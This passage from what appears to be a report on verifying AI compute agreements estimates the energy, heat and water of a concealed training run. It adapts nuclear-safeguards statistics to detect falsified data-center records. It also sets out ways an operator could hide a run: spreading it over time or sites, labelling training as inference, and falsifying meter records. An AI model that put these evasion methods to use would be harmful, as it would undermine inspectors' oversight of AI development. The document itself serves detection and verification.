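At 1.3 kW per accelerator, that is 91 GWh of IT energy. If the run lasts 90 days, it occupies about 32,500 accelerators and draws 42 MW. The facility's computers use 173 GWh in an average 90 days and 701 GWh in a year, so the run uses 53 percent of the quarter's IT energy but 13 percent of the year's. If cooling and conversion losses grow in proportion, the run uses 114 GWh at the grid connection, and its shares of the site's total energy use are the same.

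The computers turn the 91 GWh of electricity into 91 GWh of heat. At 1.47 litres per kilowatt-hour (rounded to 1.5 earlier), this heat could evaporate at most about 134,000 cubic metres of water. Including the run's share of the heat from the UPS, compressors and pumps would raise the towers' load to 111 GWh and the limit to about 163,000 cubic metres. With four cycles of concentration, the site would have to take in about 217,000 cubic metres to evaporate that much.

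### Checking the inputs against real runs

The 40 percent utilization is close to what Meta achieved with its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 380 to 400 trillion operations a second per chip on up to about 16,000 H100s, or 38 to 41 percent of peak. Meta puts the model's total training time at 30.84 million H100-hours. That would take 78 days on 16,384 chips, so 90 days is a realistic length for a large run.

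Such utilization figures describe a run while it is going well. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss open language model that took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million hours on GH200 modules, each of which joins an H100-class chip to a CPU. That is 32 percent of the H100's peak, but the 6 million hours leave out failures and downtime. The developers estimate that, with overheads included, the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 modules, which lowers utilization to 21 percent. At that rate, the worked run would need 131 million accelerator-hours, nearly twice as many as at 40 percent. Small runs can reach higher utilization. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56 percent for a run of about five days on 128 H100s, and at that rate the worked run would need only 50 million hours.

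The figure of 1.3 kW per accelerator is probably too high. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured a server with eight H100s that its manufacturer rated at 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per accelerator. The server drew a median of 7.92 kW while training a language model, and never more than 8.48 kW even in a stress test that loaded the processors and memory as heavily as possible. According to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), estimates from rated power were off by 27 to 37 percent on training workloads, compared with 11.5 percent for a model fitted to measurements.

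The server's 7.92 kW, or 0.99 kW per accelerator, excludes network switches and other shared equipment. The research organization Epoch AI includes these in its estimate for xAI's Grok 4 model. It multiplies the H100's 700 W by 2.03 for the other hardware and by three-quarters because chips in training draw less than their peak. The result is 1.07 kW per accelerator, which would put the worked run at 75 GWh. The calculations here keep 91 GWh, which may overstate the energy by about a fifth, though lost time could push the true figure back up.

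Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, 310 GWh of electricity including cooling and conversion losses, and about 750 million litres of water. It cautions that the chip-hour figure is based largely on vague public statements. A run of that size would keep every accelerator in the reference facility busy for 133 days. About a quarter of the water is used to generate electricity from natural gas, so an inspector would not expect it on the data center's bill. Epoch AI assumes that the data center itself uses 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of electricity. At that rate, the worked run's 114 GWh would require 205,000 cubic metres, which is between the calculated evaporation and the calculated intake.

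A developer also uses energy for work other than the main training run. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes the Swiss model's successor, reports about 2 million GPU-hours and 1.1 GWh for the logged training. The project's whole allocation was 9 million GPU-hours, or about 5 GWh, which also covers evaluation, trial runs, later stages of training and phases missing from the log. The allocation may be unusually large relative to the logged training, because that training continued from an existing model instead of starting from scratch. Still, a concealed project could leave a larger discrepancy than its main run alone would, unless the history honestly lists the smaller experiments.

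### Other chips and other run sizes

The worked run uses 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA rates the H100 at a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit floating-point formats, twice the 16-bit rate. NVIDIA's *Performance*, a page of benchmark results, lists 822 trillion operations a second per H100 for training the 405-billion-parameter Llama model in an 8-bit format. At that speed and 1.3 kW per accelerator, the worked run would need 34 million accelerator-hours and 44 GWh. So the number format alone can halve the energy a run of this size would use at the reference facility.

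Newer chips would reduce the run's energy use further. NVIDIA's GB300 comes in racks of 72 chips, and ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*, a reseller's summary, gives an operating power of 132 to 140 kW per rack, or about 1.9 kW per chip. NVIDIA's benchmarks show 2,646 trillion operations a second per chip on the same Llama model, so the run would use 20 GWh. On the older GB200, it would use 22 GWh, based on NVIDIA's benchmark for that chip and the 120 kW per rack that TechRadar reports.

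The energy a training run uses also depends on the model's design. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text but needs a lot of communication between chips. NVIDIA reached 1,648 trillion operations per second per GB300 when training it, and at that rate 10²⁶ FLOP would take 32 GWh. NVIDIA also says that software alone made this training 1.5 times faster on the same racks within six months. An inspector therefore needs throughput figures from the time of the suspected run, since older ones would make the expected gap too large.

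NVIDIA lists 40,000 GPUs for a 100 MW site built with its newest system, the Vera Rubin. That is 2.5 kW per GPU if the 100 MW is all IT power, and less if it includes cooling. Each GPU has a listed peak of 4,000 trillion operations a second in 16-bit formats and 17,500 trillion in 8-bit formats. At 40 percent utilization, the worked run would take 43 GWh in 16-bit formats and 10 GWh in 8-bit formats. The 40,000 figure relies on a power-management scheme that NVIDIA says fits up to 40 percent more GPUs into the same site power. Without it, each GPU might need 3.5 kW, and the run would take 61 GWh in 16-bit formats and 14 GWh in 8-bit formats.

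| Chip and number format | Assumed speed | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 40% of peak | 9.1 GWh | 91 GWh | 913 GWh |
| H100, 8-bit | Llama benchmark | 4.4 GWh | 44 GWh | 439 GWh |
| GB300, 8-bit | DeepSeek-V3 benchmark | 3.2 GWh | 32 GWh | 320 GWh |
| GB300, 8-bit | Llama benchmark | 2.0 GWh | 20 GWh | 200 GWh |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 40% of peak | 4.3 GWh | 43 GWh | 434 GWh |
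| Rubin, 8-bit | 40% of peak | 1.0 GWh | 9.9 GWh | 99 GWh |

The benchmark rows come from the company that sells the chips, and from tests on at most 1,024 chips. Time lost to failures would raise the energy used, as it did for Apertus. The Rubin rows are the least certain because they are based on a published peak and an assumed utilization.

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit format would take the reference facility 380 days, even with every H100 at full power and no other work. A site with 100 MW of GB300s could finish it in 83 days at the speed of the Llama benchmark. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days needs only 3,250 H100s and 4.2 MW, and uses 5 percent of the reference facility's IT energy for the quarter. In an honest plant with ordinary records, electricity and heat are unlikely to agree much more closely than 5 percent.

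A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest training limit that Koopmanschap and Barten list, would use 0.9 GWh on the H100s, or half a percent of the quarter's IT energy. A limit fixed in FLOP gets harder to check with an energy balance as chips improve. Based on the Llama figures, moving from 16-bit work on H100s to 8-bit work on GB300s cuts the energy by a factor of 4.6.

### What the false history would have drawn

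The inspector doesn't see the run's energy directly. The discrepancy is only the part that the false history fails to explain:

discrepancy = energy the run used − energy the history gives those chips over the same hours

If the history lists the 32,500 accelerators as switched off, all 91 GWh is unexplained. If it lists them as idle, and idle equipment draws 30 percent of full power, the history accounts for 27 GWh and leaves 64 GWh unexplained. That 64 GWh is an average of 30 MW over the quarter, or 37 percent of the quarter's IT energy.

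Measured idle power is lower than 30 percent. Latif and colleagues' server drew 1.86 kW when idle, 23 percent of its draw in training. The difference is larger for the chip alone. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that an H100 drew 72.5 W when idle and an average peak of 696 W in a stress test, while each CPU socket in the same servers idled at 64 W. Lower idle power increases the discrepancy, but Latif and colleagues also measured lower training power, which reduces it. With both of their measurements, the missing energy would be 53 GWh instead of 64.

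The falsified history would also show an oddly large number of idle hours. The reference facility has about 166 million accelerator-hours in 90 days. If each accelerator either works at full power or idles at 30 percent of it, an average draw of 80 MW means about 119 million hours of work. Without the concealed run, the history lists only 49 million, so the operator would be claiming that expensive chips sat idle 71 percent of the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would have the operator show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. This history would fail that test, because it would leave 118 million idle hours and the run needs only 70 million.

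A false history leaves a smaller discrepancy if it lists other work in place of the run. Latif and colleagues also trained an image classifier on their server, which drew a median of 4.68 kW with batches of 512 images and 6.26 kW with batches of 4,096. If the false history listed work that drew 4.68 kW per server in place of training that drew 7.92 kW, 37 GWh, or 41 percent of the run's energy, would be missing. At 6.26 kW, the missing energy would be 19 GWh. If the history listed inference that drew as much power as the training, no energy would be missing.

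Estimating how much energy declared work should have used is also hard. The classifier used 123 kWh with the smaller batches and 30 kWh with the larger ones, although the model, the images and the number of passes were the same. An inspector who knew the task but not the batch size could be wrong by a factor of four.

### Which comparison breaks

Where a discrepancy appears depends on which records are false. The table gives the discrepancies for the worked run over 90 days. Its first three rows assume that the history lists the accelerators as idle at 30 percent of full power, and that cooling and conversion losses rise and fall with IT energy.

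| What is false | Comparison that breaks | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Computation only | Metered IT energy against what the declared work needed | 64 GWh |
| Computation and power | Heat in the chilled water against recorded electricity | 67 GWh |
| | Utility's meter against the operator's | 80 GWh |
| All operator records | Utility's meter against the operator's | 80 GWh |
| | Water company's meter against the water the recorded heat would need | Up to 114,000 m³ of evaporation |
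| Label of the work, at equal power | No energy or water total | 0 |

If the operator falsifies only the computing records, the site's meters show 173 GWh of IT energy, but the declared work and idling account for only 109 GWh. The physical quantities all agree with each other, so the finding depends on the inspector's estimate of how much energy the declared work needed. The operator can dispute that estimate by claiming, for example, that the work ran inefficiently.

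Falsifying the power records as well leaves a gap that is much harder to dispute. The recorded electricity would put about 114 GWh of heat into the chilled water, but the flow and temperature readings show 181 GWh, or 59 percent more. Losses would reduce the heat reaching the water, so they can't explain the excess. This comparison also avoids the uncertain conversion from operations to energy. If the IT meter readings were false but the intake record was accurate, the facility's PUE for the quarter would be 1.98 instead of the usual 1.25.

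If the operator falsifies all its records consistently, they will agree with one another, and the inspector has to rely on outsiders' records. The utility would have supplied 216 GWh against the 136 GWh in the operator's account, a gap that no ordinary metering error could cause. The water gap is at most 70 percent of the 163,000 cubic metres calculated earlier. At a dry-cooled site, only the electricity utility's record may reveal a discrepancy. Some sites don't have a utility record that covers most of their power. Epoch AI says that mobile gas turbines appear to have been the main power source for xAI's data center while Grok 4 was in training. At a site like that, an inspector would need the gas supplier's records instead.

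If an operator labels a training run as inference, every total in the records can still be accurate. In simulations, however, the method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* could usually distinguish training from declared inference by the fluctuations in power. The false label would also leave about 18 GWh unexplained if the declared inference would normally have drawn only 80 percent as much power as the training, but the inspector would need a reliable figure for the inference's normal power use to notice it.

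### Spreading the run over time

The reference facility could finish the run in 38 days using all 77,000 accelerators. Using fewer accelerators for longer would take the same energy but make the run a smaller share of the site's power draw.

| Length of run | Accelerators | Average IT power | Share of the site's IT energy over that time | Missing share if listed as idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 48,800 | 63 MW | 79% | 55% |
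| 90 days | 32,500 | 42 MW | 53% | 37% |
| 180 days | 16,300 | 21 MW | 26% | 18% |
| 1 year | 8,000 | 10 MW | 13% | 9% |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 5 MW | 7% | 5% |

The missing energy totals 64 GWh in every row, but the cumulative error from a miscalibrated meter grows over time. A meter that is off by 2 percent misstates the facility's IT energy by 3.5 GWh over 90 days, 14 GWh over a year and 28 GWh over two years. A longer run is therefore harder to distinguish from a meter fault, even when the inspector adds up the whole period.

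The choice of balance period can similarly shrink the discrepancy. For a 90-day run, the missing share is 37 percent in a balance over exactly those days but only 9 percent in an annual total, such as the one in an EU filing. If the run began halfway through one quarter and ended halfway through the next, each quarterly balance would show about 18 percent. Monthly balances avoid most of this problem because the inspector can group them in different ways once the first gap appears.

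A developer would want to stretch a run only so far, because a model that takes two years to train comes out two years after its design, when competitors have better chips and software. The published runs above took roughly three months. A developer that cares more about secrecy than speed might still accept the delay, so an inspector can't assume that every concealed run is short.

### Spreading the run over sites

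Dividing the run among sites also shrinks the discrepancy at each one. If ten sites the size of the reference facility shared the run equally over 90 days, each would devote 3,250 accelerators and 4.2 MW to it. The missing share at each site would be 3.7 percent if the history listed those accelerators as idle. If the sites also stretched the run over a year, each would need only about 800 accelerators and 1 MW, and the missing share would fall below 1 percent.

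The size of the host site matters as much as the number of sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses groups of 5,000 chips as its example of distributed training. Seven sites of that size could complete the run in the worked example in 90 days, each using about 6.5 MW. That would be 8 percent of the average IT power at the reference facility, but nearly all the IT power at a site with only 5,000 accelerators. A history that listed those accelerators as idle would omit 70 percent of the smaller site's IT energy.

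A small site is easier to leave out of the declarations, though, and an undeclared site has no history to test. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. The worked run would once have been too big for a site under 10 MW, but at the speed of NVIDIA's Llama benchmark, about 4,900 GB300s drawing 9 MW could finish it in 90 days. Inside a declared site whose computers averaged 80 MW, those chips would account for 12 percent of the quarter's IT energy, compared with 53 percent for the H100s.

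## Testing whether a discrepancy exceeds measurement error

A missing 37 percent of a quarter's IT energy would be obvious without statistics. A gap of 3 or 4 percent could come from a small concealed run, a long one, or a flow meter that needs recalibrating. In such cases, nuclear material accountants calculate how far measurement error is likely to move the balance from zero when nothing is missing, and investigate only if the actual balance is further from zero than that. The same calculation gives the smallest run that a set of records could reliably reveal.

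### Combining the errors

The usual measure of an error's size is its standard deviation, written σ. If errors follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of them are smaller than one standard deviation. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, treat each reading as the true value plus a random error and a systematic error. For the sum of n readings from one instrument, this gives

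σ² of the sum = n × σ_R² + n² × σ_S²

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the random error in one reading and σ_S that of the systematic error, which all n readings share. Suppose the reference facility logs 1,920 MWh of IT energy a day, with a random error of 2 percent (38 MWh) and a systematic error of 1 percent (19 MWh). Over 30 days the random part grows to √30 × 38 ≈ 210 MWh and the systematic part to 30 × 19 ≈ 576 MWh. Together they come to 613 MWh, or 1.06 percent of the total. Over a year the combined error is 1.005 percent, almost all of it systematic.

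Kimpson and colleagues allow for random noise in the power meter but not for calibration error. In a real energy balance, calibration error limits how small a discrepancy can be detected. Recalibration can help if it makes the errors in different periods independent. If technicians recalibrated every instrument each quarter in this way, the systematic percentage error in the annual total would be about half that of a single quarter. An inspector can't order recalibrations retroactively, but the maintenance log may show that they were done.

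Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* derives the standard deviation of a whole nuclear material balance. The squared errors of inputs and outputs add up, since different instruments usually measure them. Errors in the opening and closing stocks partly cancel, because a scale that reads high overstates both. Similarly, when an inspector compares a data center's ratio of heat to electricity in two periods, a flow meter that reads 3 percent high in both does not affect the percentage change.

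For the reference facility, take an error of 1 percent on electricity and 3 percent on heat, which is about what the earlier examples gave for ordinary sensors and a small temperature rise. The error in the difference between the two is

√(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 percent

This assumes the inspector knows exactly what share of the electricity should end up as heat in the water. If that share is uncertain by 2 percent, the error rises to 3.7 percent.

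Adding up the known sources of error often underestimates the total. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, describes a gamma-ray method for measuring uranium enrichment. Calculations from its known sources of error predicted a random error of 1 percent or less, but comparisons of real measurements on drums of uranium oxide showed 2 to 4 percent. Metrologists call the unexplained part dark uncertainty. Some of the 5.5 percent gap between electricity and heat at the Frontier supercomputer may be dark uncertainty.

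It is therefore worth estimating the error from the records too. Grubbs' estimator does this when two instruments have measured the same series of quantities. Suppose daily electricity readings have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 26 MW², daily heat readings have a variance of 34 MW², and their covariance, which measures how far they move together, is 25 MW². If the two instruments' errors are unrelated, only real changes in load make the readings move together, so the real load accounts for 25 MW² of each variance. The remaining variance is 1 MW² for the electricity meter and 9 MW² for the heat measurement, so their random errors have standard deviations of 1 MW and 3 MW.

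In simulations with five inspections of ten paired readings each, Bonner and colleagues found that the estimate of the operator's random error was typically off by 11 percent when errors were normally distributed, and that the estimate of the systematic error was off by about 50 percent. The method assumes that nobody has falsified either series.

### Setting the alarm

An inspector has to accept some false alarms. The usual choice is a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, meaning that one in 20 balances calculated from honest records triggers an investigation. A normally distributed error exceeds 1.645σ in a given direction 5 percent of the time, so the inspector sets the alarm threshold at 1.645σ. A one-sided test is enough if the inspector is looking only for heat that exceeds the recorded electricity.

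A real discrepancy of exactly 1.645σ would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to reduce the observed gap as to enlarge it. For the alarm to go off 95 percent of the time, the discrepancy has to be another 1.645σ larger:

detectable discrepancy = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

The probability of detecting a discrepancy of size L is Φ(L/σ − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is less than x.

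The IAEA wants this level of performance for 8 kg of plutonium, its "significant quantity". That requires a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg or less, which large plants can't achieve over a year. In an example from Bonner and colleagues, a plant that handles 100 significant quantities a year with an error of 0.5 percent has a standard deviation of 4 kg. The formula gives only a 64 percent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg. A large data center has the same problem, since a fixed percentage error on a bigger total can hide a bigger run.

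Lowering the false-alarm rate raises the detectable amount only moderately. An inspectorate that checked 200 honest sites a year at a 5 percent false-alarm rate would investigate about ten of them needlessly. A rate of 0.1 percent would cut that to one every five years and raise the detectable amount from 3.29σ to 4.74σ. If the inspector tests for gaps in both directions at the 5 percent rate, the detectable amount is 3.61σ.

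The alarm level also depends on how well the inspector knows σ. Burr and colleagues consider an inspector who estimates σ from three past inspections with ten paired readings each, where systematic and random errors are equally large. If the inspector sets the alarm at 1.65 times the estimate, the probability that the false-alarm rate is at or below 5 percent is only 0.38. For a probability of 0.99, the inspector has to set the alarm at 2.94 times the estimate, which would raise the detectable discrepancy to about 4.6σ.

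### What the reference facility's records could reveal

The table applies the 3.29σ rule to the reference facility, which uses 701 GWh of IT energy in a year and 173 GWh in 90 days. It converts energy into operations using the worked run's rate of 91 GWh per 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Comparison | Standard deviation | Detectable over a year | Detectable over the right 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity against heat | 3.2% | 73 GWh (8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | 18 GWh (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) |
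| IT energy against declared computation | 15% | 346 GWh (3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | 85 GWh (9 × 10²⁵ FLOP) |

These figures assume that all of the run's energy is missing from the account. If the history lists the accelerators as idle at 30 percent of full power, only 70 percent of the energy is missing, and the smallest detectable run is about 1.4 times larger. The figures also assume 16-bit work on H100s. On GB300s running at the speed of NVIDIA's Llama benchmark, 18 GWh would be enough for about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

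The 15 percent comes from the V100 experiment, in which the best estimator had a median error of 10.4 percent. If errors are normally distributed, half are smaller than 0.674σ, so the standard deviation is about 15 percent. This is a weak basis for estimating the error at a facility of 77,000 accelerators, because independent errors in thousands of separate jobs would largely cancel, leaving any shared mistake about the energy per operation.

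*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* predicted the energy of training workloads from their duration and a fitted estimate of the server's power. The average error was 11 percent on the workloads used for fitting and 5.4 percent on others. If the errors are normally distributed, these averages correspond to standard deviations of about 14 and 7 percent, which are similar to or smaller than the previous figure. Models usually do worse on new data than on the data used to fit them, so the difference may be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 7 percent, the smallest amount detectable over 90 days would fall from 85 to 40 GWh.

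Dishonesty could make the comparison with declared computation useless. In the V100 experiment, the most effective simulated deception raised the median error to about 25 percent. If errors of that size were still normally distributed, their standard deviation would be 37 percent and the smallest detectable amount would be 122 percent of the site's IT energy, so no run would be large enough to detect.

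The next table gives the chance of detecting the worked run at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Comparison and balance period | All 91 GWh missing | 64 GWh missing (listed as idle) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity against heat, right 90 days | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Electricity against heat, full year | 99% | 89% |
| IT energy against computation, right 90 days | 97% | 79% |
| IT energy against computation, full year | 22% | 15% |

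The comparison of electricity with heat is much more sensitive, but an operator who reports both honestly faces only the weaker test.

### Choosing the balance period

A short run is harder to detect when the balance period is longer. Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981), in *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts For Fuel Reprocessing*, calculated this effect for a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, built to recover plutonium from spent fuel. In the plant's chemical separation area, the calculated probability of detecting an 8 kg loss was 0.97 for a 7-day balance, 0.82 for 30 days, 0.25 for 180 days and 0.20 for 360 days.

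Closing the balance every month and testing each month at a 5 percent false-alarm rate gives an honest site a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the monthly errors are independent. Keeping the rate for the whole year at 5 percent means raising each month's alarm threshold from 1.645σ to about 2.63σ, which makes a small, steady loss harder to detect.

Avenhaus and Jaech analysed this trade-off for nuclear plants in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*. According to Sandia National Laboratories, they found that when a loss continues over several balances in an unknown pattern, the best test over a fixed period is a single balance covering all of it. Neither a weighted average of the monthly balances nor a combination of monthly test results does better. Dividing the plant into smaller areas doesn't improve the test either. Their analysis covered only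 random errors, but Burr and Hamada later found that systematic errors don't change the conclusion. Frequent balances are better for detecting sudden losses.

Suppose the comparison of electricity with heat at the reference facility has an error of 3.2 percent each month, independent of the errors in other months. The error is then 1.8 GWh for one month and 6.4 GWh for the year.

- If 21 GWh goes missing evenly over the year, one annual test detects it with a probability of 95 percent, while twelve monthly tests have a 43 percent chance between them.
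- If 8 GWh goes missing in a single month, the monthly tests detect it with a probability of 96 percent, and the annual test with 35 percent.

In practice, much of the error comes from a calibration fault that persists all year. If all of the error persisted, the annual standard deviation would be 22 GWh instead of 6.4, and the annual test would detect the steady 21 GWh loss only 24 percent of the time.

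The finding about unknown patterns applies less strongly to data centers, because the inspector knows something about the pattern. A plutonium thief can take a few grams a day for years, whereas a developer usually wants a run finished within months. The inspector can therefore reasonably test 90-day periods as well as the full year. With four separate quarters and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for the year, the detectable amount would be about 21 GWh per quarter, compared with 18 GWh for a single test of the right 90 days. This test can miss a run that straddles two quarters, so the inspector could slide a 90-day window along the record one week at a time. Because overlapping windows give correlated results, the inspector would have to find the right alarm level by simulating unfalsified records.

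The end of the year creates the same weakness on a larger scale. Burr and colleagues note that taking half a significant quantity late in one year and half early in the next lowers the chance of detection when the inspectorate makes one decision per calendar year. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013) compares these fixed yearly decisions with tests that are updated after each new result and either raise an alarm or continue. Data-center inspectors should therefore ask for records that start several months before the suspected period and end several months after it.

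### Tests that accumulate evidence

Six months in which heat exceeds electricity by a little are more suspicious than one. A sequential test takes this into account by carrying evidence forward from month to month. The simplest version adds up the discrepancies since the start. Page's test, a form of cumulative sum common in factory quality control, discards evidence that has faded:

P_new = max(0, P_old + x − k)

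Here x is the latest discrepancy, measured in standard deviations, and k is a small allowance subtracted every month so that ordinary noise doesn't build up. The best k is half the size of the shift the inspector wants to detect. The inspector raises an alarm when P exceeds a limit. The inspector sets this limit by simulation to give the desired false-alarm rate.

Suppose k is 0.5, the limit is 3.5, and the discrepancies for six months are 0.2, −0.6, 1.5, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.4. P is 0 after each of the first two months, then rises to 1.0, 1.7, 2.8 and 3.7, so the alarm goes off in the sixth month, even though no single month's discrepancy reached 1.645. A large k is better for detecting sudden losses and a small k is better for slow ones, so nuclear accountants often run two versions of the test together. *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data* (Burr and Hamada,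 2014) uses a joint test of this kind to look for slow diversion.

A persistent calibration error would eventually trigger such a test at an honest site. To prevent this, the inspector can use the earlier months to predict each new discrepancy, then test only the difference from the prediction. If heat has exceeded electricity by 2 percent every month since January, the inspector would expect about 2 percent again in June and would be surprised by 5 percent. Nuclear accountants call the adjusted series SITMUF, for standardized independently transformed MUF.

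Bonner and colleagues compared 13 tests by simulating a year of monthly balances 100,000 times for each of several loss patterns. The table shows detection probabilities for some of these tests, with a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent for the year. Losses are in monthly standard deviations. In the columns marked A, errors in neighbouring months tend to have opposite signs, because a mistake in one month's closing stock is also a mistake in the next month's opening stock. In the columns marked B, strong systematic errors affect all the months similarly, so the monthly errors have correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7. A data center is closer to B because it has almost no stock and its calibration errors last a long time.

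| Test | 0.3 in every month: A | B | 3 in month six: A | B | 1 in each of months six to nine: A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each month alone | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Running total | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Page's test, adjusted series | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Two Page's tests, adjusted series | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
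| Best possible if the pattern is known | 0.82 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

No test detects a steady loss well when systematic errors are strong. Even a test designed for that pattern finds it only 11 percent of the time, because a small, constant loss looks just like a miscalibrated meter. A four-month block is much easier to detect because it has a beginning and an end. In column B, Page's test on the adjusted series finds it 83 percent of the time, while the running total detects it no more often than its false-alarm rate.

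This is encouraging for detecting runs of ordinary length. One monthly standard deviation at the reference facility is 1.8 GWh, so a four-month block at that level would total 7.4 GWh, or about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than half the smallest amount a single 90-day balance could reliably detect. The result depends on the systematic error staying constant, though. At Frontier, where pump flow nearly doubles each May, the heat error could change and later change back, which would look like a concealed run. The inspector would need to compare each month with the same season in another year.

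The tests also differ in how much their performance depends on the inspector's estimates of instrument error. When Bonner and colleagues allowed for uncertainty of 30 percent in the random errors and 50 percent in the systematic ones, the running total's chance of detecting the four-month loss in case A ranged from 11 to 92 percent. The chance for Page's test on the adjusted series was at least 96 percent.

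*Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) applies sequential tests to any series of differences between a measurement and a prediction, not just the overall balance. Its simulated plant has 14 daily series, one for each of 13 vessels and one for the overall balance. A data center could have a series for every feeder and cooling loop.

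Balances calculated at very short intervals are prone to timing errors. In the same work, flow changes between recorded times produced apparent volume gaps of up to 2 percent, and a much larger gap when material first began to flow. A jump in computing load between two 15-minute readings would also create apparent gaps in the electricity and heat balances. Most of these errors cancel over a day or more.

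### Reconciling several records

An inspector with electricity, heat and water records can combine all three into one estimate of what the site used. The standard method, least-squares reconciliation, adjusts the records to satisfy the energy balance while minimizing the sum of the squared adjustments, each divided by that record's error variance. It therefore adjusts imprecise records more than precise ones.

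When all three records measure the same quantity, this amounts to a weighted average. With errors of 1 percent for electricity, 3 percent for heat and 10 percent for water, the error of the combined estimate is

1 / √(1/1² + 1/3² + 1/10²) ≈ 0.94 percent

Adding heat and water to the electricity record reduces the error only from 1 percent to 0.94 percent. An inspector who wanted only more precision could buy a better electricity meter instead, so the heat and water records are useful mainly as independent checks.

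Reconciliation also tests whether the records differ by more than measurement error would explain. Suppose the three records imply an average IT power of 80, 84 and 90 MW. Their weighted average is 80.5 MW, and adjusting each record to match it takes 0.6, 1.5 and 1.2 standard deviations, respectively. The squares of these adjustments add up to 3.9. With three records and one unknown quantity, measurement error alone would push this sum above 6.0 only 5 percent of the time, so these records are consistent.

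Now suppose the operator has lowered the electricity record to 60 MW, while heat and water imply 80 and 82 MW. The squares add up to 69, far above the limit. But the reconciled estimate is 62 MW, close to the false figure, because the method gives the electricity record the most weight. The weights reflect only how precise an honest instrument would be. An inspector should therefore run the test before using the estimate. If the records fail, leaving out one at a time can help find the cause. Here, heat and water agree to within a quarter of a standard deviation when the electricity record is left out, while leaving out either of the others still leaves a large disagreement. This points to the electricity record, unless the operator's heat log and the water bill are wrong in the same direction.

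### Comparing the operator's readings with independent ones

The discussion so far concerns a loss small enough to hide within measurement error. Hakkila and colleagues distinguish this from a loss hidden by falsified data, for which the size of the measurement error hardly matters. They expect a fuel plant operator to understate what came in, or overstate what went out or what remains in stock. A data center operator hiding a run would instead understate both the electricity coming in and the heat going out. One false entry tends to require others. For example, understating a feeder's energy makes the UPS behind it appear to put out more than it receives.

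Inspectors respond by measuring a random sample of items themselves and comparing their results with the operator's. The overall difference is the D statistic:

D = (N / n) × sum of (operator's value − inspector's value)

Here N is the number of items the operator has declared and n is the number in the sample. At a fuel plant, the items might be drums, which the inspector can usually still measure. A data center's past energy use can no longer be measured, so the independent values must come from readings that someone outside the site took at the time.

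Suppose a utility won't release a full year of data but will provide daily totals for 20 days that the inspector picks at random. The operator has falsified the records for the 90 days of the worked run, recording about 890 MWh a day less than the site drew from the grid. The sample will probably include about five of those days. Their differences add up to −4,450 MWh, which D scales up to 365/20 × −4,450 ≈ −81,000 MWh, close to the true shortfall of 80 GWh. With four or six false days in the sample, the estimate would be 65 or 97 GWh. The chance of picking none of the 90 days is less than half a percent.

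Inspectors also test each item separately, commonly raising an alarm when a difference exceeds three standard deviations. Measurement error alone produces a difference that large about 0.3 percent of the time, so 20 comparisons have roughly a 5 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If the operator's and the utility's daily totals normally agree to about 17 MWh, a difference of 890 MWh is far more than measurement error would explain. Inspectors can't detect an understatement of 24 MWh, or 1 percent of the site's supply, from a single day's totals, but they might from the average of 20 days. They would first have to measure any steady calibration difference between the two meters.

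A large difference doesn't prove that the operator lied, since the inspector's value may be the wrong one. Bonner and colleagues suggest that if neither the individual tests nor D shows a significant difference, the inspector can rely on the operator's balance. Alternatively, the inspector can subtract D from the operator's balance and test the result.

Hakkila and colleagues calculated how much sensitivity an inspector loses by testing for falsification as well as for missing material. In the separation area at Barnwell, the probability of detecting a loss of 8 kg over 7 days fell from 0.97 to 0.94. It fell from 0.64 to 0.56 where the plant chops and dissolves the fuel, and from 0.26 to 0.21 in the plutonium store. These reductions are small, but Hakkila and colleagues assumed that the inspector's data are valid and that the inspector either measures about as precisely as the operator or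 can verify the operator's measurement. For electricity, a utility's billing meter can meet that standard. For heat, the only outside record at many sites is the water bill, which is several times less precise than the operator's instruments.

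## Checking time series for invented or mislabelled activity

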